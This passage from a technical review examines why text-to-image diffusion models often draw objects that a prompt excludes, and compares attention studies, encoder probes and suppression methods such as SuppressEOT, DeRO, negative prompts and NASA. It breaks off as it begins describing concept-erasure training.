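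An average over the whole network can also hide an effect in a small part of it. Each cross-attention layer contains several *heads*, which compute attention in parallel with different learned matrices. *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) traced how one image network places objects relative to each other and found that two cross-attention heads were the key components. If a similarly small number of heads controlled whether a panda appears, their attention to "panda" could drop sharply without changing the average much.

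A region of the image receives the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_i A(q,i)\,v_i$, and attention mass measures only the weights. Suppose that "glasses" has a weight of 0.05 in two prompts, and that one number in its value vector controls how strongly glasses appear. If that number is 10 in "a man with glasses" and −10 in "a man without glasses", the word contributes 0.5 in the first prompt and −0.5 in the second, so the same attention has opposite effects on the picture. An image network that handled exclusion well might even need to keep attending to the concept's name, since the name specifies what to leave out.

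An example in *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) suggests that the weighted sum is the part to examine. The goal was to keep a window out of a picture of a bicycle by steering a diffusion transformer's attention outputs away from "window". This worked when the steering applied to what the image regions had drawn from the text. Steering other attention outputs left the window in place or badly damaged the picture, and in one case it suppressed the bicycle.

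### Requested and excluded objects in newer models

Huang and colleagues measured attention in three newer models by comparing each prompt with a version they rewrote by hand to request the object. For example, they changed "with no book in sight" to "with a book in sight". The two versions are about the same length and each names the book once, so the comparison avoids dilution and repetition. The researchers generated images from both versions with the same starting noise and recorded what percentage of the image regions' attention to the text went to each token.

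The table gives their results for negated prompts, from 100 pairs of pictures. The last three columns describe the words that exclude the object (such as "no"), the words that replaced them (such as "a"), and the remaining words of the negated prompt.

| Model | Object, excluded | Object, requested | "No" and similar | Replacement words | Other words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 4.0% | 5.1% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 5.6% |
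| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.8% | 3.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 5.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 6.2% | 6.3% |

In Huang and colleagues' matched pairs, an excluded object received 15% to 21% less attention than the same object when the prompt requested it. They report a smaller gap of 10% to 17% in their main text because they average over all four kinds of prompt in OverReal. One kind places an object out of view, such as a toy in a closed drawer, and there the wording changed the object's attention by at most 3%. "Almost as much attention" is therefore a slight overstatement for negation.

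Part of the gap in attention may result from missing books rather than cause them. As a book takes shape in the picture, the regions that contain it produce queries that match the word "book", and prompts that request a book presumably lead to one more often than prompts that exclude it. The gap therefore doesn't show that the word "no" reduced the attention.

The same uncertainty affects a correlation that Huang and colleagues report between attention and failure. As attention on the target's name rose from its lowest to its highest level, the share of failed pictures rose from 44% to 77% in FLUX.1-dev, from 59% to 92% in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and from 68% to 88% in Qwen-Image. Failures became less common as attention on the excluding words rose. But each token also gets a larger share of attention in a short prompt than in a long one, and the published figures don't separate out the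 effect of prompt length.

The words that exclude the object got less attention than ordinary words in all three models: 0.46 times as much in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and just over 0.7 times as much in the other two. But short grammatical words may get little attention whatever they mean. In FLUX.1-dev, "no" received slightly more attention than the words that replaced it, so the lower attention in that model is not specific to negation. In the other two models, "no" received 16% to 18% less attention than its replacements.

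Training can change how much attention negation words receive, at least in a related kind of model. *What "Not" to Detect* (2025) reports that a system that locates objects from a description gave these words minimal attention. Fine-tuning the system's deeper layers made attention to them consistent across layers.

### How far the two studies agree

In both studies, a concept's name keeps most of its attention when the prompt is written to exclude the concept. The sizes of the two drops in attention can't be compared, because Zhang and colleagues report the change in total attention mass without the starting value, while Huang and colleagues report each token's share. If the names in Zhang and colleagues' study started near an even share, their relative drop could be as large as the one Huang and colleagues report.

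The findings about the excluding words are also compatible, because a word can receive some attention, as Zhang and colleagues report for "forget", and still receive less than an ordinary word, as Huang and colleagues report for "no". But neither study measured the other's wording, so the per-token figures for "no" may not apply to "forget".

A further experiment by Huang and colleagues casts doubt on whether attention explains either failure. They ran their prompts through Qwen-Image's official rewriter, a language model that expands a short prompt into a detailed one. The rewriter nearly always kept the exclusion in negated prompts and often gave it a separate sentence, such as "No toilet is visible in the frame". The table shows how much attention the excluded object received, relative to the average token in the same prompt, and how often the object appeared in the images.

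| Model | Relative attention, original prompt | Relative attention, rewritten prompt | Object appeared, original prompt | Object appeared, rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.77 | 1.05 | 43% | 33% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.85 | 0.99 | 64% | 34% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.82 | 0.58 | 64% | 81% |

Failures fell in the first two models and rose in Qwen-Image, the opposite of what would happen if attention on the name determined the outcome. Only the change for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large is clearly bigger than the sampling error, and the rewritten prompts also add about a hundred tokens of other detail, which gives the network more to draw. Attention may still contribute, but a low share of attention on the excluded object's name evidently doesn't keep the object out of the image.

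### Whether the exclusion reaches the image network

Low attention on "no" would be harmless if the encoder had already encoded the negation in the vector for the excluded object. Attention to "horse" could then convey the exclusion to the image regions. Huang and colleagues tested this by giving a linear classifier only the target word's vector, taken from the layer that supplies the image network. The classifier predicted whether the vector came from the original prompt or from the version that requests the object.

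The classifier was right on 95% of negated prompts with the smaller of Stable Diffusion 3.5's two CLIP encoders, 96% with the larger one, 95% with T5, and 100% with Qwen-Image's encoder. Guessing would give 50%. The test used target words that were not in the training data, so the classifier could not succeed by memorising particular objects.

This goes further than the classifier of Sammani and colleagues, which used a summary of the whole sentence, because it locates the mark of negation in the vector for the excluded object. Huang and colleagues didn't run the classifier on other words in the prompt, so those words' vectors may carry the mark too. In "no horse anywhere in the scene", for example, the vector for "scene" might also carry it, and a network using both vectors could not determine which of the two the prompt excludes.

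Qwen-Image's encoder is a language model that can answer in words, so they also gave it each prompt and asked whether the target would be visible in a faithful picture. It correctly answered "no" for every negated prompt. Some of this may reflect a bias toward "no", because it gave the same answer for 24% of the prompts that requested the object. Even so, its answers depended heavily on the negation, while Qwen-Image drew the excluded object in 64% of its pictures.

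Huang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between how clearly a prompt's vectors encoded the instruction, as measured by the classifier's margin, and how often the prompt failed. The correlation ranged from −0.28 to 0.28, depending on the encoder and kind of prompt. If weak encoding caused the failures, prompts with clearer encoding should have failed less often. A classifier can detect differences that the image network has never learned to use, so the network may be unable to use an instruction that the classifier detects easily.

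### Generators that don't use CLIP

Stable Diffusion 3.5 still relies partly on CLIP. Its Medium version joins the outputs of two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL into one sequence of 410 vectors, according to *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026). FLUX.1 also combines CLIP with T5-XXL, as *NanoFLUX* (2026) describes.

FLUX.2 models use different encoders. Black Forest Labs (2025), which develops them, states that FLUX.2 pairs its image network with a 24-billion-parameter version of Mistral-3 that processes both text and images. Vercel's *FLUX.2 [klein] 9B*, a page for customers who rent access to the smaller model, lists an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 language model instead.

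| Generator | Text encoder |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | CLIP |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP and T5-XXL |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct |
| FLUX.2-klein-9B | Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) |
| FLUX.2-dev | Mistral-3 (24 billion parameters) |

The documentation for the last three lists no CLIP encoder, yet Qwen-Image often drew the horse that a prompt excluded, and FLUX.2-klein-9B scored lowest on negated statements in NegT2IBench. A weak CLIP encoder therefore can't explain all these failures. It may still be a major cause in Stable Diffusion v1.5, because two systems can fail in the same way for different reasons.

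The language model's ability to follow instructions also helps less here than in a chat, because the model never writes a reply. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* describes how Qwen-Image's software puts the user's prompt in a chat format, discards the vectors for the first 34 tokens, which belong to a fixed system message, and passes the rest to the image network. In an ordinary chat, a language model asked to forget van Gogh and then describe a picture of him might leave his style out of the description. The image network instead receives vectors for the original words, including his name.

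### Changing the encoder while keeping the image network

Replacing the text encoder in a trained generator tests the encoder's contribution more directly, but the results are mixed. *VSF* (2025) notes that Park and colleagues reported gains from putting NegationCLIP into two versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining the image network. When Elfatairy and colleagues tested the same replacement in Stable Diffusion 1.5, the overall score rose from 14.5% to 14.9%, which is less than the 0.7 points or so that scores on this benchmark vary by chance. For prompts with a single negated statement, the score rose from 44.1% to 44.3%.

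The benchmark may explain part of the disagreement, because it tests negated properties and relations, whereas *VSF* describes the earlier result as measuring whether whole objects were omitted. Elfatairy and colleagues' two runs also used different guidance scales, 9.0 and 7.5, so a small effect of the encoder could have appeared in either direction, which is why they call the result suggestive.

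Even if replacing the text encoder does not improve suppression, the original encoder could still be at fault. The image network was trained on the old encoder's vectors, so a new encoder has to produce similar vectors for the network to generate sensible images. If the new encoder represents negation in a direction that the network never learned to use, the negation will not affect the image, however clearly it is encoded. Retraining the image network with the new encoder would avoid this problem, but then any improvement could come from either one.

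*Negation without Confusion* (2026), however, presents DeRO, a method that changes only the encoded prompt, and reports better exclusion in Stable Diffusion v1.5, Stable Diffusion 3, SDXL and FLUX.1. The image networks in these models can evidently leave an object out when they receive suitable vectors.

Whether this makes the encoder responsible depends on what it is supposed to produce. An encoder that keeps the horse in the vectors and marks it as excluded has preserved the prompt's meaning. But an image network that has learned to draw whatever the vectors name will leave out the horse only if the vectors do not contain it. Developers could change either part to fit the other. The mismatch arises because they usually train the two separately. *ImageTTS* (2026) describes this for a smaller FLUX.2 model, whose encoder stays frozen while the image network learns.

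### Why a name predicts a picture

The way an image network learns suggests why it would come to draw whatever the prompt names. The argument has three premises:

1. The network learns which pictures accompany which encoded captions.
2. A caption that names something usually accompanies a picture that shows it.
3. The network receives nearly the same vectors for a caption that negates the thing as for one that affirms it, or has not learned to use the difference.

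If all three hold, the name of a concept predicts its presence, even in a prompt that excludes it.

The first premise follows from the squared error that the network learns to minimise. For such an error, the best possible prediction is an average over all the training examples that fit the current situation:

$$\epsilon^{*}(z_t,t,c)=\mathbb{E}\left[\epsilon\mid z_t,t,c\right].$$

Suppose that $c$ is the encoding of a caption that names a lamp. The average then splits into pictures with a lamp and pictures without one:

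$$\epsilon^{*}=P(\text{lamp}\mid z_t,c)\,\epsilon_{\text{lamp}}+P(\text{no lamp}\mid z_t,c)\,\epsilon_{\text{no lamp}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{lamp}}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{no lamp}}$ are the average noise in each group. At the start of generation, the latent $z_t$ is almost pure noise and contains no sign of a lamp. The two probabilities therefore depend almost entirely on how often pictures with the encoding $c$ show one. FLUX.2 predicts a velocity, the direction in which to move the latent, instead of the noise, but models of this type normally minimise a squared error as well, so the same reasoning applies.

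An invented example shows what this means in numbers. Suppose that 1,000,000 training captions name a lamp and 1,000 of them negate it. Suppose also that every affirming caption goes with a picture of a lamp and every negating caption with a picture that lacks one. If the network can't tell the two kinds of caption apart, it learns from all of them together, and the probability of a lamp is

$$\frac{999{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000}=99.9\%.$$

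An ideal network trained on these captions would draw a lamp in about 999 of every 1,000 pictures for "a desk without a lamp", even before classifier-free guidance exaggerated the prompt's effect. The exact share of negated captions matters little, since at the 0.93% that Park and colleagues counted in LAION-2B, the network would still draw a lamp about 99.1% of the time. Captions that mention a lamp their pictures don't show would lower this figure further, but even if 5% of the affirming captions in the example did so, it would still be about 95%.

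### Which premise fails, and what would change it

Real generators do better than this. On OverReal's negated prompts, the open-weights models drew the excluded object in 34% to 64% of pictures, far below 99.9%. The classifier results also show that the vectors can be told apart, at least for the encoders that Huang and colleagues tested. For models with those encoders, the argument depends on the second half of the third premise, that the vectors differ but the image network has learned to use the difference only in part.

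Rare examples would produce this kind of partial learning. When the encodings differ, the training objective rewards leaving the lamp out, because the best prediction for the 1,000 negated captions is a picture without one. But a network that treated all million captions alike would make worse predictions for only one caption in a thousand, so training would do little to correct it. Many real negations don't refer to anything missing from the picture, so useful examples are even rarer.

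A better encoder, one that gave "a lamp" and "no lamp" clearly different vectors, would make the simple form of the third premise false. The second premise would still hold, because a better encoder can't change which captions the image network learned from. Qwen-Image appears to be an example. Its encoder separates negated prompts almost perfectly, but its image network often draws the excluded object anyway.

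The second premise would no longer hold if developers added many captions that truthfully state what a picture lacks. The name "lamp" would then be a less reliable sign of a lamp, and the network would have to use the rest of the encoding to predict well. This would help only if the encoder distinguished captions noting a lamp's absence from captions for pictures with a lamp. Where CLIP's vectors barely differ between the two, adding such captions might just make lamps less common for every prompt that mentions one. Elfatairy and colleagues also expect progress to require training on examples that contain negation, though they haven't tested this.

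Another result fits the idea that each mention of a name makes the named thing more likely to appear. Huang and colleagues took prompts that mention something in a comparison, such as "as fierce as a tiger", and added the sentence "No tiger should appear in the image." Five open-weights models drew the thing mentioned in 54% of pictures without this sentence and 66% with it. For prompts about something a person remembers or imagines, the rate barely changed, from 86% to 85%, perhaps because it was already so high.

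Even truthful captions would do little to teach the generator what "forget" means, because a command to forget doesn't describe any picture. Developers could pair such commands with pictures that obey them, but that would train the generator to follow instructions, which is a different task from learning what captions describe.

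## Ways to suppress a concept without changing the model's weights

Training on new captions or commands changes the image network, but researchers have also tried to suppress concepts without changing it, by editing the text embedding, replacing the text encoder, or altering the calculation at each denoising step. They can also use each of these methods to test why instructions in the prompt fail. For example, if editing the text embedding is enough to remove a man's glasses, the image network can draw a man without them.

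### Deleting glasses from the encoded prompt

Li and colleagues encoded "a man without glasses" and replaced some of the resulting vectors with zeros before passing them to the image network. Zeroing the vector for "glasses" left glasses in the pictures, and so did zeroing all the padding vectors. Zeroing both removed the glasses, so the word and the padding each carried enough information for the network to draw glasses.

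Across 1,000 images, zeroing both lowered the detection score from 0.819 to 0.084. The score is the detector's average confidence that glasses are present, not the share of images that contain them.

The glasses in these pictures therefore came largely from the text, since the score would have stayed high if the network put glasses on men regardless of the prompt. But zeros are unlike anything the encoder normally produces, and Li and colleagues note that this edit often changes other parts of the picture. Some of the fall in the score may come from pictures that no longer show an ordinary face.

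They also tried setting the attention on the word "glasses" to zero, but this did not remove the glasses. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that an object can appear even when its name gets a low share of attention. One simple explanation is that, in Stable Diffusion, image regions can get the same content from the padding tokens.

Zeroing worked less well on longer prompts. When ChatGPT added 8, 16 or 32 words of description after "a man without glasses", zeroing the same vectors gave scores of 0.393, 0.455 and 0.427. CLIP's causal mask can explain this, because every added word comes after "glasses" and so its vector can contain information about the glasses. Li and colleagues found that zeroing still worked on a long prompt if most of its words named visible things, as in "a man with a beard wearing glasses and a hat in blue shirt". They advise users to avoid long abstract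 descriptions.

### How SuppressEOT edits the embedding

Zeroing is too crude for practical use, so Li and colleagues developed a gentler method, SuppressEOT, named after the end-of-text tokens that serve as padding. It relies on the padding vectors being highly redundant. In a test on 100 images, the researchers rebuilt the padding from an average of about eight underlying patterns and got nearly identical pictures.

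The method first edits the vectors in four steps:

1. The user marks the word to suppress, such as "glasses".
2. The software puts that word's vector and all the padding vectors side by side in a matrix $\chi$. For "a man without glasses", the matrix has 73 columns.
3. A singular value decomposition, $\chi=U\Sigma V^{\top}$, splits the matrix into separate patterns. Each pattern has a singular value $\sigma$, which measures how much it contributes.
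4. The software replaces each singular value with $\hat{\sigma}=\sigma e^{-\sigma}$, rebuilds the matrix, and puts the new vectors back into the embedding.

The formula in the last step nearly erases strong patterns and leaves weak ones mostly intact. A singular value of 10 becomes 0.0005 and a value of 5 becomes 0.03, while a value of 0.1 falls only to 0.09.

This helps only if the strongest patterns contain the unwanted object. In one example, deleting the two strongest patterns removed the glasses, but deleting the 70 weakest did not. But the padding encodes the whole prompt, so its strongest patterns presumably describe the man too. He probably stays in the image because the method leaves the vector for the word "man" unchanged.

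SuppressEOT then adjusts the whole embedding during the first 20 denoising steps. It looks for an embedding that minimises

$$\lVert \hat{A}_{\text{keep}}-A_{\text{keep}}\rVert^2-0.5\,\lVert \hat{A}_{\text{remove}}-A_{\text{remove}}\rVert^2,$$

where $A$ is the attention that the original embedding produces and $\hat{A}$ is the attention that the edited one produces. The first term keeps attention to the other words close to the original. The second rewards moving attention to the unwanted word away from where it was.

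This adjustment produces most of the suppression. On 100 captions of ordinary photographs, the average detection score for the unwanted object was 0.451 without any editing and 0.367 after the singular-value step. Adding the term that protects the other words lowered it to 0.333, and the full method lowered it to 0.132. The singular-value step accounts for only about a quarter of the total reduction. SuppressEOT is also slow, adding about half a minute per image.

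These captions, such as "A laptop on sofa", contained no negation. The method removed the laptop because the user had marked that word, and it would do the same with "a sofa without a laptop". Its success is evidence that the image network can leave out an object once the object has been removed from the embedding, but provides no evidence about whether the encoder handles "without" correctly.

Results for artistic styles were mixed. On prompts that asked for van Gogh's style, the CLIP score for his name fell from 0.877 to 0.645. For Tyler Edlin, a much less famous artist, the score barely changed, from 0.741 to 0.740. CLIP may recognise Edlin's style poorly, so the score isn't enough to tell whether suppression failed. But a method that works for van Gogh may not protect a lesser-known living artist.

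### A bakery without bread

Some objects are hard to exclude because the rest of the prompt implies them. *Negation without Confusion*, the October 2026 paper that presents DeRO, reports that generators correctly draw a room without bread but tend to include bread when asked for a bakery without it. According to the paper, this happens because the text embedding for "bakery" already includes bread. If so, deleting the word "bread" would leave much of the problem unsolved.

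DeRO therefore uses a language model to describe what the picture should look like instead:

1. The language model receives the thing to exclude ("bread") and a description of the desired scene ("an empty shop interior with clean shelves").
2. It writes one set of prompts about bakeries full of bread, and another about bakeries with bare or tidy shelves. Its instructions forbid words such as "without" and "no" in the second set.
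3. The generator's own text encoder turns both sets into vectors.
4. For each set, the software calculates the average vector and the main direction in which the vectors differ from one another.
5. It uses these to edit the embedding of the original prompt, which then goes to the unchanged image network.

Write $x$ for the original embedding, $P_S$ for the projection onto the bread-free set, and $P_B$ for the projection onto the set with bread. Each projection moves a vector to the nearest point on the line through that set's average, along its main direction. The edited embedding is

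$$\hat{x}=(I-P_B)P_S\,x+P_S(I-P_B)\,x .$$

The first term moves the embedding to the bread-free set and then subtracts the bread component. The second does the same steps in reverse order, which is meant to recover style details that the first term loses.

The test used 480 negated prompts about objects. A model answered questions about each picture, and the TIFA score measures how well the answers agree with the prompt. The table gives the scores by negating word.

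| Word in the prompt | Stable Diffusion v1.5 | With DeRO | FLUX.1 | With DeRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| missing | 0.142 | 0.358 | 0.845 | 0.765 |
| empty | 0.252 | 0.455 | 0.450 | 0.951 |
| nothing | 0.525 | 0.526 | 0.855 | 0.868 |
| nobody | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.805 | 1.000 |
| without | 0.166 | 0.458 | 0.250 | 0.667 |
| no | 0.722 | 0.812 | 0.762 | 0.802 |
| Average | 0.460 | 0.595 | 0.661 | 0.842 |

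DeRO greatly improved both models' low scores on "without", but it barely changed their scores on "nothing" and lowered FLUX.1's score on "missing". Each word had its own prompts, so the differences between words may partly reflect different objects and scenes. Some values, such as 0.250 for "without", recur exactly across models and methods, which suggests that some words had few prompts. The averages are therefore more reliable than individual rows.

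*Negation without Confusion* also ran SuppressEOT on these prompts in Stable Diffusion v1.5, where it raised the average only from 0.460 to 0.484. That is much weaker than the results Li and colleagues reported, but it comes from the developers of a competing method, who used a different measure. SuppressEOT may also have less to suppress in newer generators. The DeRO paper found an average similarity between words and padding of 0.40 in the U-Net models it examined, compared with 0.02 in diffusion transformers.

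### How much of the user's prompt DeRO keeps

DeRO's formula has a consequence that the paper doesn't discuss. The method uses only one direction for each set, because this gave the best results. Call the two averages $m_S$ (bread-free) and $m_B$ (with bread), and the two directions $v_S$ and $v_B$. Expanding the formula gives

$$\hat{x}=2m_S-m_B+a\,v_S-b\,v_B,$$

where the original embedding affects only the two numbers $a$ and $b$. Everything else comes from the language model's prompts. The main part can also be written as

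$$2m_S-m_B=m_B+2\,(m_S-m_B),$$

which has the same form as classifier-free guidance with a scale of 2. DeRO starts from the average description of a bakery with bread and moves towards the average description without bread, then the same distance again.

The result therefore depends heavily on how well the language model describes the desired scene. In a separate test, the average score ranged from 0.503 to 0.711 depending on the language model and the way of choosing its prompts. The paper's comparisons don't include giving the generator only one of the bread-free prompts, such as "A clean bakery interior with organized display shelves". If that scored as well as DeRO, rewriting the prompt would be enough, without the vector arithmetic.

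The paper's scores are also not entirely consistent. In the main comparison, FLUX.1 scored 0.661 without DeRO and 0.842 with it, but in a separate analysis the score with DeRO was only 0.556. The two tests may have used different prompts, though the paper doesn't say so. Better support comes from 32 volunteers, who ranked pictures from FLUX.1 by how well they matched the prompt. Pictures made with DeRO ranked clearly above those from the unmodified model. (The paper also tests DeRO on the styles of van Gogh and Picasso, against methods that change the model's weights.)

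### A new encoder for an old image network

DeRO and SuppressEOT both remove content from the embedding. NegationCLIP is instead designed to encode the negation better, but the image network must still act on it. In the test by Elfatairy and colleagues, it barely changed the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The guidance scale also differed, so even a clear difference could not have been attributed to the encoder alone.

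Their detailed results give another reason to doubt that the encoder helped with negation. Accuracy rose from 14.0% to 15.5% on prompts with two negated statements, but it rose as much, from 7.3% to 8.8%, on prompts with two positive statements. Both changes are within the benchmark's margin of error of about 2 points.

The contrast with DeRO is informative because both methods changed only the encoded prompt in Stable Diffusion v1.5. The comparison is rough, since DeRO was tested on missing objects and Elfatairy and colleagues tested negated properties and relations. Still, the results fit the idea that this image network generates what its input describes and can't use a signal that means "leave this out".

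### The arithmetic of a negative prompt

A negative prompt gets around this problem by leaving the exclusion to the sampler. With a main prompt $c$ and a negative prompt $n$ in place of the empty one, the guidance formula becomes

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n)\big]=s\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c)-(s-1)\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t,n).$$

At a scale of 7.5, the sampler multiplies the main prediction by 7.5 and subtracts 6.5 times the negative one.

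As a simplified example, suppose a single number measures how strongly a prediction points towards an unwanted object X. The number is 0.1 for an empty prompt, 0.2 for a main prompt that doesn't mention X, 0.9 for a main prompt that says "without X", and 1.0 for a negative prompt that consists only of X.

| Main prompt | Negative prompt | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| says "without X" | empty | 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) | 6.1 |
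| doesn't mention X | empty | 0.1 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 0.1) | 0.85 |
| doesn't mention X | X | 1.0 + 7.5 × (0.2 − 1.0) | −5.0 |
| says "without X" | X | 1.0 + 7.5 × (0.9 − 1.0) | 0.25 |

If the main prompt says "without X", guidance pushes the picture strongly towards X. Leaving X out of the main prompt removes most of this push, and adding X as a negative prompt reverses it. If X appears in both prompts, the two predictions nearly cancel.

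Small differences can change the result of that cancellation. If the negative prompt pointed towards X with a strength of 0.8 instead of 1.0, the last row would give 0.8 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.55, and the picture might well contain X. Users who fill in the negative prompt should therefore also delete "without X" from the main prompt. For an unlearning instruction, they would also need to replace the request for van Gogh with a request for something else.

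Li and colleagues tested negative prompts in this difficult situation, using captions that named the unwanted object. On their 100 photograph captions, the average detection score fell from 0.451 to 0.141, nearly as low as with SuppressEOT. On 50 captions about cars, it fell only from 0.664 to 0.513, while SuppressEOT reached 0.042. Results would vary like this if the outcome depended on a close balance between two predictions, but Li and colleagues didn't measure them. They also found that negative prompts often changed the structure and style of the rest of the picture.

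### When the subtraction takes effect

Even without this conflict, the negative prompt can act later than the main prompt. Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, tracked both prompts' attention maps over the 30 denoising steps of Stable Diffusion v2. When the main prompt asked for a woman with glasses, attention to "glasses" settled on her face within the first four steps, but when "glasses" was in the negative prompt, this took until the eighth step.

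Ban and colleagues attribute the delay to how guidance works. At each step, the network makes the two predictions separately, and they affect each other only through the image produced by earlier steps. The negative prompt therefore can't remove glasses from a face until the face has appeared. Across ten pairs of prompts, the influence of negative nouns peaked at about step 5. The influence of negative adjectives, such as "rusty" for a coin, peaked at about step 10, because the object had to take shape first.

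Removal can fail if the negative prompt's attention reaches the unwanted object too late. In one successful example, attention reached an unwanted potted plant between steps 4 and 7. In a failed example, attention didn't reach the right place until step 8, when the plant was almost fully formed, and the subtraction changed only fine details.

Applying a negative prompt only at the start of generation can make the unwanted concept appear when it otherwise wouldn't. Ban and colleagues used a prompt that normally produces a person without glasses. When they applied "glasses" as a negative prompt for the first three steps and then removed it, glasses appeared in the final image. They call this *reverse activation*.

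The proposed explanation is that subtracting a shape from a plain background leaves a trace of that shape, much as adding it would, and the network tends to turn the trace into a complete object. The negative prompt holds this tendency back while it is active, but the object can form once the prompt is no longer applied. In a test with five pairs of prompts, the negative prompt made the main prediction point more towards the unwanted object, which supports the first part of the explanation.

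The evidence for the second part is weaker. Ban and colleagues argue that the predictions have a kind of momentum, because the noise predicted at consecutive steps is up to 99.5% similar. But consecutive steps start from nearly the same noisy latent, so their predictions would be similar anyway. Ban and colleagues also don't say how often reverse activation happens.

These findings suggest waiting a few steps before applying the negative prompt, which would also protect the picture's layout. Ban and colleagues compared using it throughout with using it only in steps 5 to 15. They generated pictures from captions in six datasets, identified an object in each picture, and regenerated the picture with that object as the negative prompt. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret images, judged the results, and people also judged some of them.

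| Negative prompt applied | Object removed, according to GPT-4V | Object removed, according to people |
|---|---|---|
| At all 30 steps | 63% | 80% |
| At steps 5 to 15 | 54% | 65% |

(The paper's caption assigns these figures the other way round, but its text and its ratio between the two methods only make sense if the lower figures belong to steps 5 to 15.)

Using the negative prompt for the shorter period removed fewer objects but preserved more of the original picture. GPT-4V judged the resulting pictures closer to the original in 83% of comparisons, and people did so in 88%. Neither schedule removed objects reliably. People counted more removals than GPT-4V did, but even they found that a fifth of the objects remained when the negative prompt was active throughout.

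### Generators with one to four steps

Some newer generators produce a picture in one to four steps instead of 30 to 50. This leaves little or no time for the negative prompt to act on the unwanted concept, or for later steps to correct the image if the subtraction goes too far. In *Supercharged One-step Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Negative Prompts*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that applying the ordinary guidance formula in a single step produced pictures with unnatural blending.

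They moved the subtraction inside the network. In their method, NASA (short for Negative-Away Steer Attention), each image region draws on the main prompt and the negative prompt separately. This gives two attention outputs, $Z^{+}$ and $Z^{-}$, and the network continues with

$$Z=Z^{+}-\alpha Z^{-},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the exclusion. NASA can therefore subtract content, which attention weights within a single prompt can't do. It adds about 2% to the amount of computation, whereas ordinary guidance doubles it.

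The table shows how often the finished pictures lacked the unwanted feature.

| Generator | Steps | No negative prompt | Ordinary guidance | NASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell | 4 | 23% | 30% | 100% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 1 | 44% | 0% | 99% |
| SDXL-LCM | 4 | 43% | 14% | 97% |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 4 | 27% | 25% | 100% |
| SDXL-DMD2 | 1 | 25% | 0% | 100% |

With ordinary guidance, the negative prompt usually did worse than no negative prompt, and with one step it never succeeded. NASA almost always succeeded, but Nguyen and colleagues used only a small set of prompts and 100 images per model. In their example, the main prompt is "A photo of a person" and the negative prompt is "male". This is an easier test than a bakery without bread, because the main prompt doesn't name the unwanted feature and a picture of a woman is an easy alternative.

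Normalized attention guidance (NAG), which Chen, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues introduced in 2025, also steers the attention outputs away from a negative prompt. On the DeRO paper's prompts, it raised FLUX.1's average score from 0.661 to 0.826, close to DeRO's 0.842. The two methods tied on "without" at 0.667, while NAG did better on "no" (0.942 against 0.802) and DeRO did better on "empty" and "nobody". Volunteers ranked NAG between DeRO and the unmodified model. NAG acts on attention and DeRO acts on the text embedding, so their similar scores show that researchers can suppress objects at more than one point in the same generator.

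*VSF* (value sign flip), presented at ICLR 2026, also targets few-step generators. It reverses the sign of the value vectors that come from the negative prompt, so that attending to "glasses" pushes a region of the image away from glasses. As Elfatairy and colleagues point out, its benchmark pairs each of its 200 prompts with a separate negative prompt. The benchmark therefore measures how well the method excludes things listed in a negative prompt, and doesn't test whether the generator can follow a "without" in the main prompt.

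### What the working methods supply

The successful interventions show that most of the failures don't come from a simple inability to draw a man without glasses or a bakery without bread. But none of these methods requires the generator to work out from a sentence which thing should be missing. With SuppressEOT, the user marks the word to remove. With a negative prompt, the user puts it in a separate field, and NASA and *VSF* rely on the same separation. With DeRO, a language model receives the excluded object and the desired scene separately and writes descriptions that avoid the object. An ordinary negated prompt requires the generator to identify the excluded thing from the sentence and then leave it out.

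A successful repair does not show that the fault lies in the part it changes. Negative prompts work by changing the guidance formula, but the formula only amplifies a preference that the network already has. Editing the embedding shows that a different encoder output would solve the problem, but not that the original output lacked the necessary information.

A more direct test would have a classifier like Huang and colleagues', instead of the user, choose the word for SuppressEOT to remove. Pairs such as "a desk with a lamp and no chair" and "a desk with a chair and no lamp" would require the classifier to identify which object is negated, since both prompts contain "no". If the classifier chose the right word and the object disappeared, the encoder's output must have contained information about which object to exclude, and the ordinary prompt would fail because of how the image network uses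 that information.

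## Changing the weights: concept erasure compared with instructions

An unlearning instruction doesn't change the model's weights, so a user who wants fifty pictures free of van Gogh's style has to repeat the instruction in all fifty prompts, even with a better text encoder.

But Thaker and colleagues' instruction to forget Harry Potter worked fairly well on GPT-4, even though it also left the model's weights unchanged. Unchanged weights therefore don't explain why such instructions fail in image generators.

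Concept erasure has a different purpose, which is to stop the model from producing a concept for anyone, including people who ask for it by name. Even then, the model may not forget the concept completely. *Forget-Me-Not* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) defines concept forgetting as separating the prompts for a concept from its visual content. By that definition, a model has forgotten Elon Musk once his name no longer produces his face, even if the weights could still produce it some other way.

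### Training the network to steer away from a name

One of the earliest erasure methods, ESD (short for Erased Stable Diffusion), comes from Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. They wanted a new model whose pictures $x$ have the probability

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}},$$

where $c$ is the target concept and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The more clearly a picture shows the concept, the less likely it becomes. For the noise prediction, this gives the target

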